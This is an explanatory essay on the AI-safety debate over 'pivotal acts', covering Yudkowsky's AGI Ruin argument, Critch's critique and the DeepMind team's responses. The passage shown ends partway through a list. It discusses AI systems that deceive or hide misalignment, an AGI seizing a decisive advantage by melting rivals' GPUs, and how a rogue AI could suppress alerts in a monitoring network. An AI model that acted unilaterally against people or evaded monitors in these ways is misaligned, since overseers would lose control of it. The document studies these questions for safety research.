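# The Debate over Pivotal Acts in AI Safety

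## What "pivotal act" means and how the dispute began

A pivotal act is a deliberate action that ends the danger of an AI destroying humanity, or that greatly raises the odds of a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the term in 2015. A public dispute began in 2022, when he argued that humanity will survive advanced AI only if an early developer uses its system for such an act. Several researchers who share much of his worry rejected that conclusion.

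The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work at or above human level. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Richard Ngo (2022) wrote that AGI may surpass people at many important tasks within decades, and that without substantial preventive effort it will likely pursue goals people would find very undesirable. Alignment is the task of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky (2022) set a much lower bar for alignment in *AGI Ruin*, the essay at the centre of the dispute, where he wrote, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept an AGI that performs some enormous feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

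Suppose a careful company builds AGI first and clears that bar. Its competitors will still go on buying chips and reading the same published research. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building only something weak and harmless would not stop them either. He remarked that a sponge is very safe, but making one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could still build an AI that destroys humanity, and the dispute is over how that period ends and who ends it.

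### A guarded term

Yudkowsky's definition appears on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which he wrote much of the material. The current version of *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long horizon is meant to exclude actions whose effects fade over time. The page also labels the phrase a "guarded term", which means that readers should take special care not to stretch its meaning.

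The guard is needed because supporters of a favourite project, when shown that it matters less than they had hoped, tend to look for a chain of reasoning by which it is still relevant. Yudkowsky's example is a researcher who wants a grant for AI safety and proposes a paper on self-driving trucks and unemployment. The researcher argues that unemployment could slow growth, which could make countries more hostile, which would make it harder for them to prevent an AI arms race. Yudkowsky grants that each link might hold. But truck drivers' jobs are only one of a great many influences on relations between countries, so the effect on humanity's chances is tiny. The paper is attractive mostly because the researcher knows how to finish it.

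He makes the threshold more precise with an analogy to a deck of cards. Most cards stand for ordinary AI products, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are those that turn out well, and black aces are those that turn out badly. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A card that slows the dealing by one per cent changes nothing important. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but still not pivotal. To count as pivotal, a card would have to do something like change the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red.

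In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a pivotal act, an AI of limited scope scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would have more than 800 years to work on alignment in one calendar month. They might still fail, and the danger would remain when the month was over, but Yudkowsky counts the event as pivotal because it would change the prospects so much. He also lists a drastic enhancement of human intelligence as a potential pivotal act, which would not require AI. So under the original definition, an act can be pivotal even if it doesn't end the acute risk period by itself or involve AGI.

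Yudkowsky wanted the concept of a pivotal act for a problem in AI design. It is easy to build an AI that does nothing dangerous (he gives Google Maps as an example). The hard part is finding a task that would transform humanity's prospects and that an AI could carry out without the skills and freedom that would make it dangerous. If such a task exists, developers should build a system that does that task and as little else as possible.

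### From a web page to a slogan

The first version of the page used "pivotal" for any event that would make a large difference a billion years on, for better or worse. Its examples included a misaligned AI taking over the universe. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, found this confusing. The answer to a question such as "what is the easiest pivotal act?" depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts, since destruction looks far easier. On 16 November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, Bensinger restricted the term to good events. Bad events are now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both.

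According to the revised text, "researchers" had come to use the narrower sense. One irritated reader guessed that these researchers were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. That may be unfair, but the vocabulary did come from a small circle, and most outsiders first encountered it in conversation.

The most important conversations were a series of written exchanges that MIRI published from November 2021. In the first, which appeared the day before the edit, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky expected a period of, at best, three months to two years in which only a very few actors would have AGI, and he said somebody had to "flip the gameboard" within that time. His stock example was an act of worldwide sabotage in which self-replicating nanomachines melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. Readers new to the term would have learned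 it from this example. Yudkowsky said at once that he did not plan to do this and had a different act in mind, which he did not name.

Many people did infer the term's meaning from context. Raymond Arnold (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, thought most had done so without ever reading the article. He recalled that he had begun to hear the phrase only in 2020 and that it spread quickly with the MIRI conversations. In the entry *Pivotal act* on a personal wiki, for example, Issa Rice offers an explicit guess, with question marks, that the term means something that lets a single entity take over the world, or perhaps prevents others from doing so. Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, was still correcting people who equated the phrase with using AGI for world conquest.

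Arnold himself complained about a different error, in which people applied the term to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting solution, so six years are enough if that plan needs six years to work. Arnold agreed, and said that people who used the term loosely had usually not thought about how to use the extra time.

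Another commenter wanted to drop the phrase. He argued that it draws an artificial line between pivotal and other actions and sends people looking for heroic deeds, whereas engineers usually make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection rather than one grand intervention. Arnold replied that anyone who dislikes the frame should leave it alone rather than dilute it. He did want people to keep asking, as the term prompts them to, whether a plan actually gets humanity out of the acute risk period. He thought many helpful-sounding proposals do not, even in combination. That seems the best argument for the term, and it does not depend on there being a single act.

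### The exchange of 2022

The best-known criticism of pivotal acts came before the best-known argument for them. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had earlier worked at MIRI, published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) on 19 April. *AGI Ruin* followed on 5 June, and Arnold posted his complaint two days later. On 17 June Critch published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), which quotes *AGI Ruin* and proposes that many institutions could bring about the necessary change together. Paul Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), appeared on 19 June. Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation, and had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to Daniel Filan's (2021) introduction of him on the podcast *AXRP*. On 12 August Victoria Krakovna, a research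 scientist at DeepMind, posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), which collects anonymous comments from eight team members, who spoke for themselves and not for the company.

Critch's April post replied to an argument he had heard from dozens of people in conversation, not to *AGI Ruin*. He reported that at least a dozen of them were not joking. As he set it out, the argument was that unaligned AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably cause that extinction. The conclusion was that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepted both premises, but in the second he replaced "the group allows" with "the world allows". That change already contains much of the later disagreement, because if the world allows the danger, then the world,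 and not just one laboratory, might stop allowing it.

### Four ideas in one phrase

By the summer of 2022, "pivotal act" implied at least four things: the act is decisive, it is a single discrete event, a small group does it without everyone else's consent, and the group uses AGI to do it. Only decisiveness is part of Arbital's definition. The word "act" suggests a discrete event, but the Arbital page doesn't limit how long an act may take or how many people may take part.

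Different critics objected to different parts of the idea. In his first post, Critch mainly objected to one AGI team forcibly shutting down all the others without consent, even if nobody gets hurt. In his second, he objected to relying on "a single agent-like entity", whether a person, an institution or an AI, for the whole change of course. Christiano wrote that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall a great deal. The eight DeepMind researchers agreed that the acute risk period must end, but rejected the assumption that it ends through "a discrete unilateral action by a small number of actors". In individual comments, one of them mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and disliked only the suggestion of a single fast move, since a strategy on a human timescale would probably work. Another said that people could end the risk period without an AGI doing it for them.

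Judging by the Arbital page, the critics were partly attacking something Yudkowsky never meant. In *AGI Ruin*, however, he combines most of the elements they criticized. He argues that while few actors have AGI, they must use it for "some single very large thing", and that every known candidate lies outside what politics would currently accept. He was less strict about who takes part. When a reader asked how a company could melt the world's GPUs without its own government seizing the AGI, Yudkowsky conceded that he saw no realistic path, and said he could more easily imagine DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. Even so, the critics' narrower sense is closer to his 2022 argument than his own definition is.

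The two senses can differ widely in some cases. Destroying AI hardware does not always qualify as pivotal, even though it resembles the standard example. In the discussion around the first MIRI conversation, Yudkowsky considered a nuclear strike on every chip factory on Earth and denied that it would be pivotal, because a generation later the factories would be back or better algorithms would run on the old machines. A reader disagreed, arguing that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would multiply the time for alignment research by between five and twenty. Whether the strike counts as pivotal depends on how long one thinks humanity has and on what it would do with the extra time. Nanomachines that melt the GPUs and then prevent anyone from networking new ones are a clearer case, because they suspend development for as long as necessary. But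 that is hardly one discrete event, since the melting might take a day while the prevention would have to continue for years, much like policing.

A treaty to halt AI development would be negotiated openly by many governments, would not require AGI, and might take years to come into force, so it is not a pivotal act in the sense that Critch attacked in April. It could be one under the original definition if it held. The closest example on Arbital is a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, which the page classes as borderline, and a treaty would normally be weaker. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that restraint among powerful actors only postpones the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. By that standard, a treaty that covered chips but not algorithms would be insufficient.

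An AI that proves major theorems fails for another reason, which is that nobody has found a way to save the world with it. Yudkowsky imagines a system confined so tightly that it can only output formal proofs, in the standard axioms of set theory, of statements chosen beforehand. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the statement is provable. This might be quite safe, and it would advance mathematics, which may help alignment research, but only as one input among many, like the truck drivers' jobs. He allowed that somebody might think of a better use, in which case MIRI would make the device a research priority. He made much the same point to Ngo in 2021, saying that a fairly shallow AI might be enough to save humanity if aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous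 problem in number theory. Without such an offer, the proof would not be enough. Arbital's list of events that are not pivotal includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, along with curing cancer. AIs proved famous conjectures in 2026, and this did not end the acute risk period.

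## Yudkowsky's argument that a pivotal act is necessary and cannot be weak

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that every AI that is safe because it is weak has the same limitation as the theorem prover: running it does not stop anybody else from building an AI that kills everyone. His essay is a list of 43 numbered points, and this argument takes up points 4 to 9:

1. If the leading developers hold back, they only delay disaster, because chips and better algorithms keep spreading to others (point 4).
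2. A developer who builds only a weak, harmless AI does not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one (point 5).
3. While few actors have AGI, therefore, one of them must use it for an act that does stop the others (point 6).
4. No AI that is "passively safe", meaning harmless because of its limited ability whatever its aims, can carry out such an act (point 7).
5. An AI that is good at the tasks people want done will also be good at tasks they do not want done, so nobody can confine it to the useful ones (point 8).
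6. Whoever carries out the act must therefore run an AI that could kill everyone, and must rely on its design to prevent that (point 9).

The argument that an AGI must act depends on the first two premises and on a third, that people cannot stop rival developers by ordinary means such as law or negotiation. Most of the disagreement is about this third premise, which Yudkowsky adds in point 7. He says there that people cannot solve the problem now because their opponents are roughly as capable as they are.

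Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success, so his argument does not depend on perfectionism. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain death for everyone to anything better, and that a team that managed this could probably push the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He also thinks alignment is possible, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that humanity has a time limit and also has to succeed on its first attempt with a dangerous system, and he thinks either condition alone would be a grave threat.

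### How the DeepMind team rated the argument

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports how eight researchers rated every point on Yudkowsky's list. All eight had read the essay, but some rated the points from the original wording and others from summaries of a sentence or two. The researchers sorted the published ratings for each point from agreement to disagreement, so readers cannot trace one person's answers through the list.

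Survey respondents gave each point a single rating, though the team itself wrote that two separate scores would have been better. Respondents often agreed with a claim as stated but thought it implied less danger than Yudkowsky supposed, and many of these cases ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". An "unclear" could therefore come from someone who thought the claim was true but not very important.

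The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Not all eight commented on every point, so the numbers below don't represent all eight.

| Point in *AGI Ruin* | Team's summary | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 4. The world cannot just decide not to build AGI | Among the most controversial | 3 unclear, 1 mostly disagreed |
| 5. Building only a weak system is not enough | Among the most controversial | 2 agreed, 3 disagreed |
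| 6. A pivotal act is necessary | Among the most rejected | 1 mostly agreed, 2 unclear, 2 disagreed |
| 7. There are no weak pivotal acts | Among the most controversial | 3 agreed with a qualification, 1 disagreed |
| 8. Abilities spread beyond the wanted tasks | Among the most accepted | 1 agreed with a condition |
| 9. A pivotal act requires a dangerous system | Among the most controversial | 2 agreed with a condition, 1 mostly disagreed, 1 disagreed |

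Some of the agreement depended on earlier premises. One respondent accepted that a weak system is not enough only on the assumption that the world cannot cooperate. Comments on points 8 and 9 accepted those claims on the condition that a weak system is not enough. So for at least some of the team, much of the argument depended on whether cooperation can work.

### Restraint as mere delay

Yudkowsky expects the number of people who can build a lethal AGI to grow even if every large company holds back. As hardware and algorithms improve, building one takes a smaller share of the world's computing power. He guesses that five more actors will be able to do it within two years of the first.

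None of the four DeepMind researchers who commented fully accepted this. One thought events over the next decade might let people buy time. Another agreed that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but thought Western AI companies could cooperate and that this might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy more time. A third said that extreme things can happen in world politics when circumstances are extreme. The fourth mostly disagreed with Yudkowsky, but "more on principle" than because they saw a stable solution.

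A reader of the survey offered the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Governments signed it after scientists found that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and use of the gases fell by 99.7%. But the reader noted that about 15 years passed between the discovery and the treaty, far longer than Yudkowsky's two years. Another reader replied that the gases, unlike AI, had never mattered much to the economy and were easy to replace.

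In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, posted that April, the pseudonymous blogger lc calls this premise "probably wrong". Lc points out that the requirements for training leading models have grown exponentially since 2022, and that building and running them requires close cooperation among many hundreds of thousands of people. Lc concludes that governments could prevent this work for more than two years if they were serious, even if algorithms kept improving. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never denied this, and had said that restraint only delays the danger and that somebody in a small country with enough chips would eventually succeed.

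The commenter is right about the text. But a delay of ten or twenty years could still undermine the larger argument, because people might use the time to solve alignment without an AGI performing a pivotal act. The argument requires restraint to fail before anyone finds another solution, and Yudkowsky's point about spreading hardware does not establish that it will.

### What "burn all GPUs" is for

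People often suggest using AI only for some task that seems safe. Yudkowsky usually answers that the task, such as making a sponge, would not stop Facebook's laboratory from building dangerous AI. Less often, he answers that the task is more dangerous than it looks. Three of the five DeepMind comments on this point were disagreements. One was that narrow AI could help people cooperate. The other two were that researchers should treat reducing extinction risk with fairly narrow systems as a problem to solve, rather than assume it is hopeless.

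Yudkowsky offers "burn all GPUs" as an illustration, calling it a "mild overestimate" of the power and machine intelligence an act would need to stop everyone else. He would prefer an easier act, because making nanomachines safely hunt for chips across the whole surface of the Earth would be needlessly hard. But he says that if burning the GPUs were the easiest act that would work, it would be the correct answer and he could not disown it.

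Melting every GPU is an overestimate of how difficult a pivotal act has to be, but an easier act would still have to be extremely powerful. Yudkowsky told one reader that if an AI could send nanomachines to find and melt every GPU without harming people or vital infrastructure, it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, or to credibly threaten to. Whoever controlled the nanomachines would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose their will on everyone else, including states.

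He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Many fail, he says, because the system in question either is too weak to do that or would not be easy to align if it were strong enough. He dismisses, for example, the proposal to let GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He says this would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook, and if it somehow did, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. Methods that rely on many practice runs also do badly, because nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs before other people notice.

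The test is fair only if safety requires a single act of roughly that size. An AI that makes a treaty somewhat more likely, or speeds up alignment research, automatically fails it. Lc complains that the framing misleads people into overestimating how powerful an AI must be to help, which makes the situation look more hopeless than it is. Christiano had made a similar objection in 2022.

The most hostile DeepMind comment on point 6 proposed other uses for an AGI, including explaining the risks of misalignment and helping people design better regulation. Instead of a tiny group that saves the world, the researcher expected a tiny group that would want to build a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, while the vast majority of people would support not building it and would be content with many more limited systems. One reader replied that explaining the risks is useful only if it eventually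 leads to something that stops every owner of a personal computer from destroying the world. Another answered that only companies would be able to build AGI for the foreseeable future, but later withdrew the comment. The two replies differ on how quickly the technology would spread.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks no weak act exists

A weak pivotal act would have to be something that a passively safe AI can do, that stops every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that people cannot already do without AI. Yudkowsky says nobody has named one because "nothing like that exists". In his view, if people cannot do the task themselves, they need a system that can do things they were not close to working out, and such a system is no longer weak.

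Three of the four DeepMind researchers who commented agreed, with qualifications. One agreed if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", another agreed if the bar is to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and the third had caveats about cooperation. The fourth disagreed, and suggested that there might be engineering solutions that do not need a broadly capable autonomous AI, or any AI at all. Much of the agreement is close to a matter of definition, because an act that single-handedly and permanently stops everyone else from building AGI would obviously take great power. Whether humanity needs such an act is a separate question.

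Yudkowsky's inference also has a gap, because people may be unable to do something that is too much work even if they could understand every step. Lc says that the AIs of April 2026 were much better than lc at finding security flaws and could read an application's entire source code in a few minutes, yet did basically nothing that lc could not have followed if they had explained it. Lc was answering Yudkowsky's separate claim that people cannot check any plan powerful enough to save the world, but the observation is also relevant here. It would matter less for a task that depends on new science, such as building nanomachines.

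Even if the useful task is fairly modest, Yudkowsky expects an AI that can do it to have dangerous abilities too. By analogy, nobody can build a self-driving system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because whatever drives the red car can drive the blue one. The DeepMind team largely accepted this. Lc thinks it "just turned out to be wrong" in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on practice environments for particular skills, and when they pay to train one skill more, the AI improves at it much faster than at everything else.

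Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where lc posted, replied that companies have trained models hardest in software engineering, a skill that people worried about AI would rather models lacked. He also argued that specialised training takes a model only a little beyond its general level, and that large gains in one field require gains in all of them. Lc asked why companies don't then simply train on mathematics and wait for the other skills to follow. Habryka's best guess was that a model trained so narrowly would stop improving even at mathematics. A third participant leaned towards lc's view but said the question was hard to settle without numbers, which nobody in the discussion had. Lc's evidence shows that abilities can improve at different rates, but not that a company could train an AI to be superb at alignment research while keeping it poor at everything dangerous.

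Yudkowsky compares an AGI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless operators actively maintain the right conditions. One DeepMind researcher mostly disagreed with point 9 because of its framing, but accepted that an AGI doing something pivotal would not be passively safe. The same researcher also expected people to run unsafe AGIs that do nothing pivotal. If so, humanity may face the danger in Yudkowsky's last premise whether or not anyone attempts a pivotal act. Another researcher thought that people could end the acute risk period by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI, without ever running a system with dangerous abilities.

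### Probability first, then norms

A reader asked Krakovna whether the team thought a pivotal act was unlikely to be necessary or objected to the mentality behind it. She answered that the disagreement was mainly about probability, as most of the team thought it unlikely that humanity needs a discrete action by a small group that "flips the gameboard". The team also had normative objections, for which she referred the reader to Critch. A colleague added that the team expected other strategies to reduce the risk more than pivotal acts would, but not to eliminate it.

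The two kinds of objection are connected. In a January 2023 interview, Krakovna said that deploying an AGI to prevent anyone else from deploying one is very risky, and that the pivotal-act framing rests on the assumption that there is no other way. She traced this assumption to MIRI's pessimism about coordination. She was more hopeful, especially about Western companies, and thought global cooperation might not be necessary. Someone who shared MIRI's pessimism might accept the risk of a pivotal act, because they would be weighing it against near-certain extinction.

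Krakovna reviewed the survey around the start of 2024 without repeating it. She thought the overall pattern of answers probably still held, or had moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. Progress in AI governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation. She also thought that AIs were becoming useful for alignment research a little faster than they were becoming able to deceive, but warned that this could change. By April 2026, a commenter on lc's post was arguing that this had begun to change. The commenter wrote that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied heavily on its models being unable to hide misalignment, and that this evidence was becoming less reliable as the models improved.

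Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave the podcast host Robert Wiblin a more recent account of his views in December 2025. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, he emphasised that the opinions were his alone. Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but knows of no compelling argument that it will happen by default. He expects AI to improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labour. He also expects years to pass between the first automated AI researchers and a full "intelligence explosion", in which AIs greatly accelerate their own development. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a forum post with the transcript, his team usually plans for somewhere between three months and five years ahead and does not wait until it knows how to align a superintelligence.

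On this view, people would have time to respond to problems as they appear, and there would be less need for one enormous act. Shah thinks AI could speed up safety research about as much as the rest of AI research. He is less confident about governance, because it takes different skills and the people who work on it may not want to use AI in the same way. This is a problem for his colleagues' reply to Yudkowsky, since several of them hoped cooperation and regulation would make a pivotal act unnecessary.

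### Whether even a strong act is feasible

Even if only a strong act would work, it might be impossible to carry out. An engineer who commented on Critch's first post argued that the obstacle is time and resources, not intelligence. In the engineer's experience, thinking of a solution is probably less than 1% of the work of making it real.

The engineer compared a cyberattack on every rival project with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet's makers, probably two states, knew exactly which machines they were attacking, but they destroyed only about 10% of the centrifuges by the best estimate the engineer knew. Centrifuges spin so fast that bad commands can make them tear themselves apart, and GPUs have no comparable weakness. An attacker would need perhaps hundreds of different exploits for different systems, some of them on networks not connected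 to the internet, and would have to set them all off at once. Even then, the rivals would have spare chips in storage.

Nanomachines would first require new factories. Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took more than a year during it. Each time a design failed, the team might have to order parts again. At 12 to 15 weeks a round, Yudkowsky's two years would allow six to eight rounds, even if assembly and testing took no time. Even with a perfect design, a contractor could wire the equipment wrongly. The project would also cost billions of dollars, and the engineer expected technicians to talk about it in bars long before it was finished.

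Yudkowsky describes a quicker route in his account of how a hostile AI might kill everyone. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, which produces a tiny factory that builds the rest. An aligned AGI could presumably do the same. If this worked, it would avoid most of the delays the engineer describes. If it didn't, a hostile AI would be delayed too, as the engineer recognised, and people would have longer to notice it and respond. The objection therefore makes a pivotal act less feasible but also less urgently needed.

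Politics is a separate obstacle. The reader to whom Yudkowsky suggested a pact with Singapore doubted that a small state could protect the project, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and Singapore would be under enormous pressure after destroying so much of other people's property. Another person replied that Singapore would be a less attractive target if it had an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects. That may be right, but the ally would then be part of the plan from the beginning, and the act would look more like an alliance between states than the work of one laboratory.

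### Whether shutting down rivals buys enough time

*Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* describes how the people in charge could still end up in a hurry after a pivotal act stops every competing project. In its main scenario, a limited AI turns a group of cognitively enhanced people into software, keeps them sane, and gives them unlimited time to decide what goals a far more powerful AI should have. A majority can vote to launch the powerful AI or to take away a member's vote. The most recently enhanced members then discover that the enhancement procedure has changed their values. The others may take away their votes if they find out, so these members have a reason to push for an immediate launch. They are also the most capable people in the group and may be very persuasive.

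The hurry is dangerous because the goals they choose may have a flaw that nobody has found. The essay's example is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. This version would give a lot of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and nobody noticed the problem for many years, even though the proposal was well known. People who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal are not necessarily good at finding such flaws.

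The same essay also describes a simpler scenario that requires only ordinary politics. A two-thirds majority of voters can authorise the powerful AI, but the majority that favours one set of goals is shrinking every year, so it has a reason to act before it loses the vote.

An act that removes all outside competition may therefore still leave the hardest decision to people who are racing one another, though this does not weaken Yudkowsky's claim that humanity needs a pivotal act. The essay's original title said that a "pivotal act AI" might not buy a lot of time, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an act which does not buy ample time is not pivotal. Another commenter, Martin Randall, answered with Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, who might still fail, and Wentworth accepted the correction. The essay's author changed the title anyway, because shutting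 down the rivals might turn out to be a mistake, in which case it would not count as a pivotal act under Arbital's definition. As another participant remarked, it may be impossible to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal.

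## Critch's case against planning a pivotal act, and for change spread over many institutions

Andrew Critch's objection would apply even if a pivotal act were feasible and gained plenty of time. A laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals by force has to prepare for years, and Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that the intention does harm throughout those years, before anyone has an AGI to use.

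Critch uses "force" to mean anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The laboratory might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or release tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone. It might have an AI mass-produce media campaigns to get competitors legally shut down. Or it might demonstrate one of these powers and tell competitors to stop "or else".

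### What the intention does to a laboratory and its rivals

Critch first argues that a laboratory planning a pivotal act must recruit people who will take, or at least tolerate, a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions will stop wanting to work with them. The stance also causes distrust inside the laboratory. As it grows, the staff no longer all know one another, and when a recruit doubts the plan, colleagues may suspect a future traitor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds the chief executive's worry that an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI against the employer.

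If the team does get a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Haste would be especially dangerous then, because the AI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways the team doesn't understand.

Competitors will react as well, since they are likely to hear of the plan when employees change jobs. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, because sabotage can go wrong, and they will expect the winner to take control of everything. Critch thinks this fear would make them race harder and take more risks.

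These are all predictions, and Critch gives no example of a laboratory that tried such a plan. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in one. A commenter doubted the point about racing, because AI companies already had so many reasons to race that one more would hardly matter. Another commenter agreed that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but wanted a norm that good people who happen to be able to perform one should go ahead. Well-meaning teams would then not need to race each other, since each would be happy for any of the others to win. That would work only if the teams could recognise each other as well-meaning, which is difficult when they know a rival might destroy their hardware.

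The same commenter worried more about a team acting before it was sure of its own AI, but saw the decision of when to act as an ordinary weighing of risks and asked why teams would be biased in making it. Critch's account of recruitment suggests they would be biased because people who joined a laboratory to carry out the act, and have waited years for the chance, are poor judges of whether to wait longer.

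### The step Critch rejects

Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that some project will probably cause it unless someone intervenes. He does not think it follows that the first group to build a safe AGI should destroy its rivals' hardware, because that group does not have to act alone. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other capabilities that neutral, influential outsiders had not thought possible. It can show them these capabilities, and they can then help regulate the technology.

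He therefore separates two ideas. Idea A is that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear devices that knock out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which would do less collateral damage than explosives. Idea B is that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these weapons. Critch accepts only Idea A, so he objects less to force than to a private laboratory planning to use it. He doesn't say which institution should have the weapons instead.

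John Wentworth answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating this research and plenty of frightening demonstrations, and still had not banned it. He asked how a demonstration of AI would do better. He added that AI is the harder case, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and no giant economic incentive favours gain-of-function research.

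Yudkowsky called Idea A "obviously impossible in real life" and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be vastly simpler. Critch replied that he might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet if he were watching from outside the universe, but he didn't think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive. When another commenter asked for three of the "many viable options" for regulation that Critch had mentioned, nobody in the thread listed them.

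Readers on a second forum thought Critch had misdescribed the disagreement. One wrote under the April post that people who favour pivotal acts know outside help is possible but are much more pessimistic about getting it, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who can't persuade the United Nations to care. That seems right. The argument for a pivotal act is valid once its defenders add the premise that outsiders won't act in time, so the question is whether that premise is true.

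Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring the fear and panic leading up to the act. Wentworth replied that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for everyone else's reactions, but neither of them offered an estimate that the other could check.

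Another commenter doubted that acting unilaterally would be easier. After melting the chips, the laboratory would have to stop anyone from making more while every government treated it as an enemy, so it would need an AI that could defeat their armed forces and perhaps govern in their place. Building such an AI safely might be no easier than persuading governments. Wentworth agreed that melting the chips would not be enough. He suggested AI-driven propaganda, or nanomachines that are extremely hard to eradicate and do little except destroy GPUs, but said he did not mean either as a realistic plan.

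The most useful suggestion in these exchanges was to treat the choice as a matter of degree. One reader wrote that somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and somebody who already ruled the world would need no technical skill. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this and said he had considered writing about the trade-off between doing the most good alone and respecting other people's consent.

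### Many hands instead of one

In June Critch clarified that he did not oppose a drastic change of course. He used "pivotal outcome" to mean a state of the world that puts humanity on a safe path, however it comes about, and "pivotal process" to mean reaching such an outcome through many acts by many institutions.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, is made much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories. Critch admits that the example needs far more detail, and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make humanity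 safe.

Critch quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop everyone else. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody will have to run a dangerous AI. Critch instead concludes that nobody should try to get the whole change from one actor, because any actor strong enough to deliver it would be unsafe. He argues that many institutions can change the world piece by piece, without raising alarm about a plot to transform it overnight. He says this would be safer and more practical than a unilateral act, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

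Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and monitor every computer. He asked what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether its drones would kill politicians who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary.

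Two other readers then discussed whether anyone could build the monitoring system. One, a pseudonymous engineer who has worked on secure hardware, thought people can already make computers practically impossible to hack remotely by having them accept only a few fixed kinds of message. A detector of rogue AIs can't be so restrictive, because it has to read whatever the suspect sends. In the engineer's design, a group of machines inspects the traffic and sends alerts in a fixed, encrypted format to a central computer with no connection to the wider internet. A person reviews each alert before anything happens. An AI that took over one of the inspecting machines could still report a false location or suppress an alert.

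The second reader saw four possibilities, all of them bad:

- An imprecise detector that reacts readily will shut down everybody's computers.
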